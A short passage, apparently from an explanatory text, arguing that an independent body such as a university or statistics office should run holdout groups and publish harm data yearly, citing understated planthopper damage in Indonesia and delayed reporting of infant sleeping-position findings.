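An operator may also have reasons to ignore bad news, as the Indonesian officials who understated planthopper damage did. A separate body, such as a university or a national statistics office, could choose the holdout group, collect the harvest data and publish the results. It would need to do this every year to avoid long delays in reporting harm. The researchers who recorded babies' sleeping positions in the 1970s did not publish their findings until 1986 or later.
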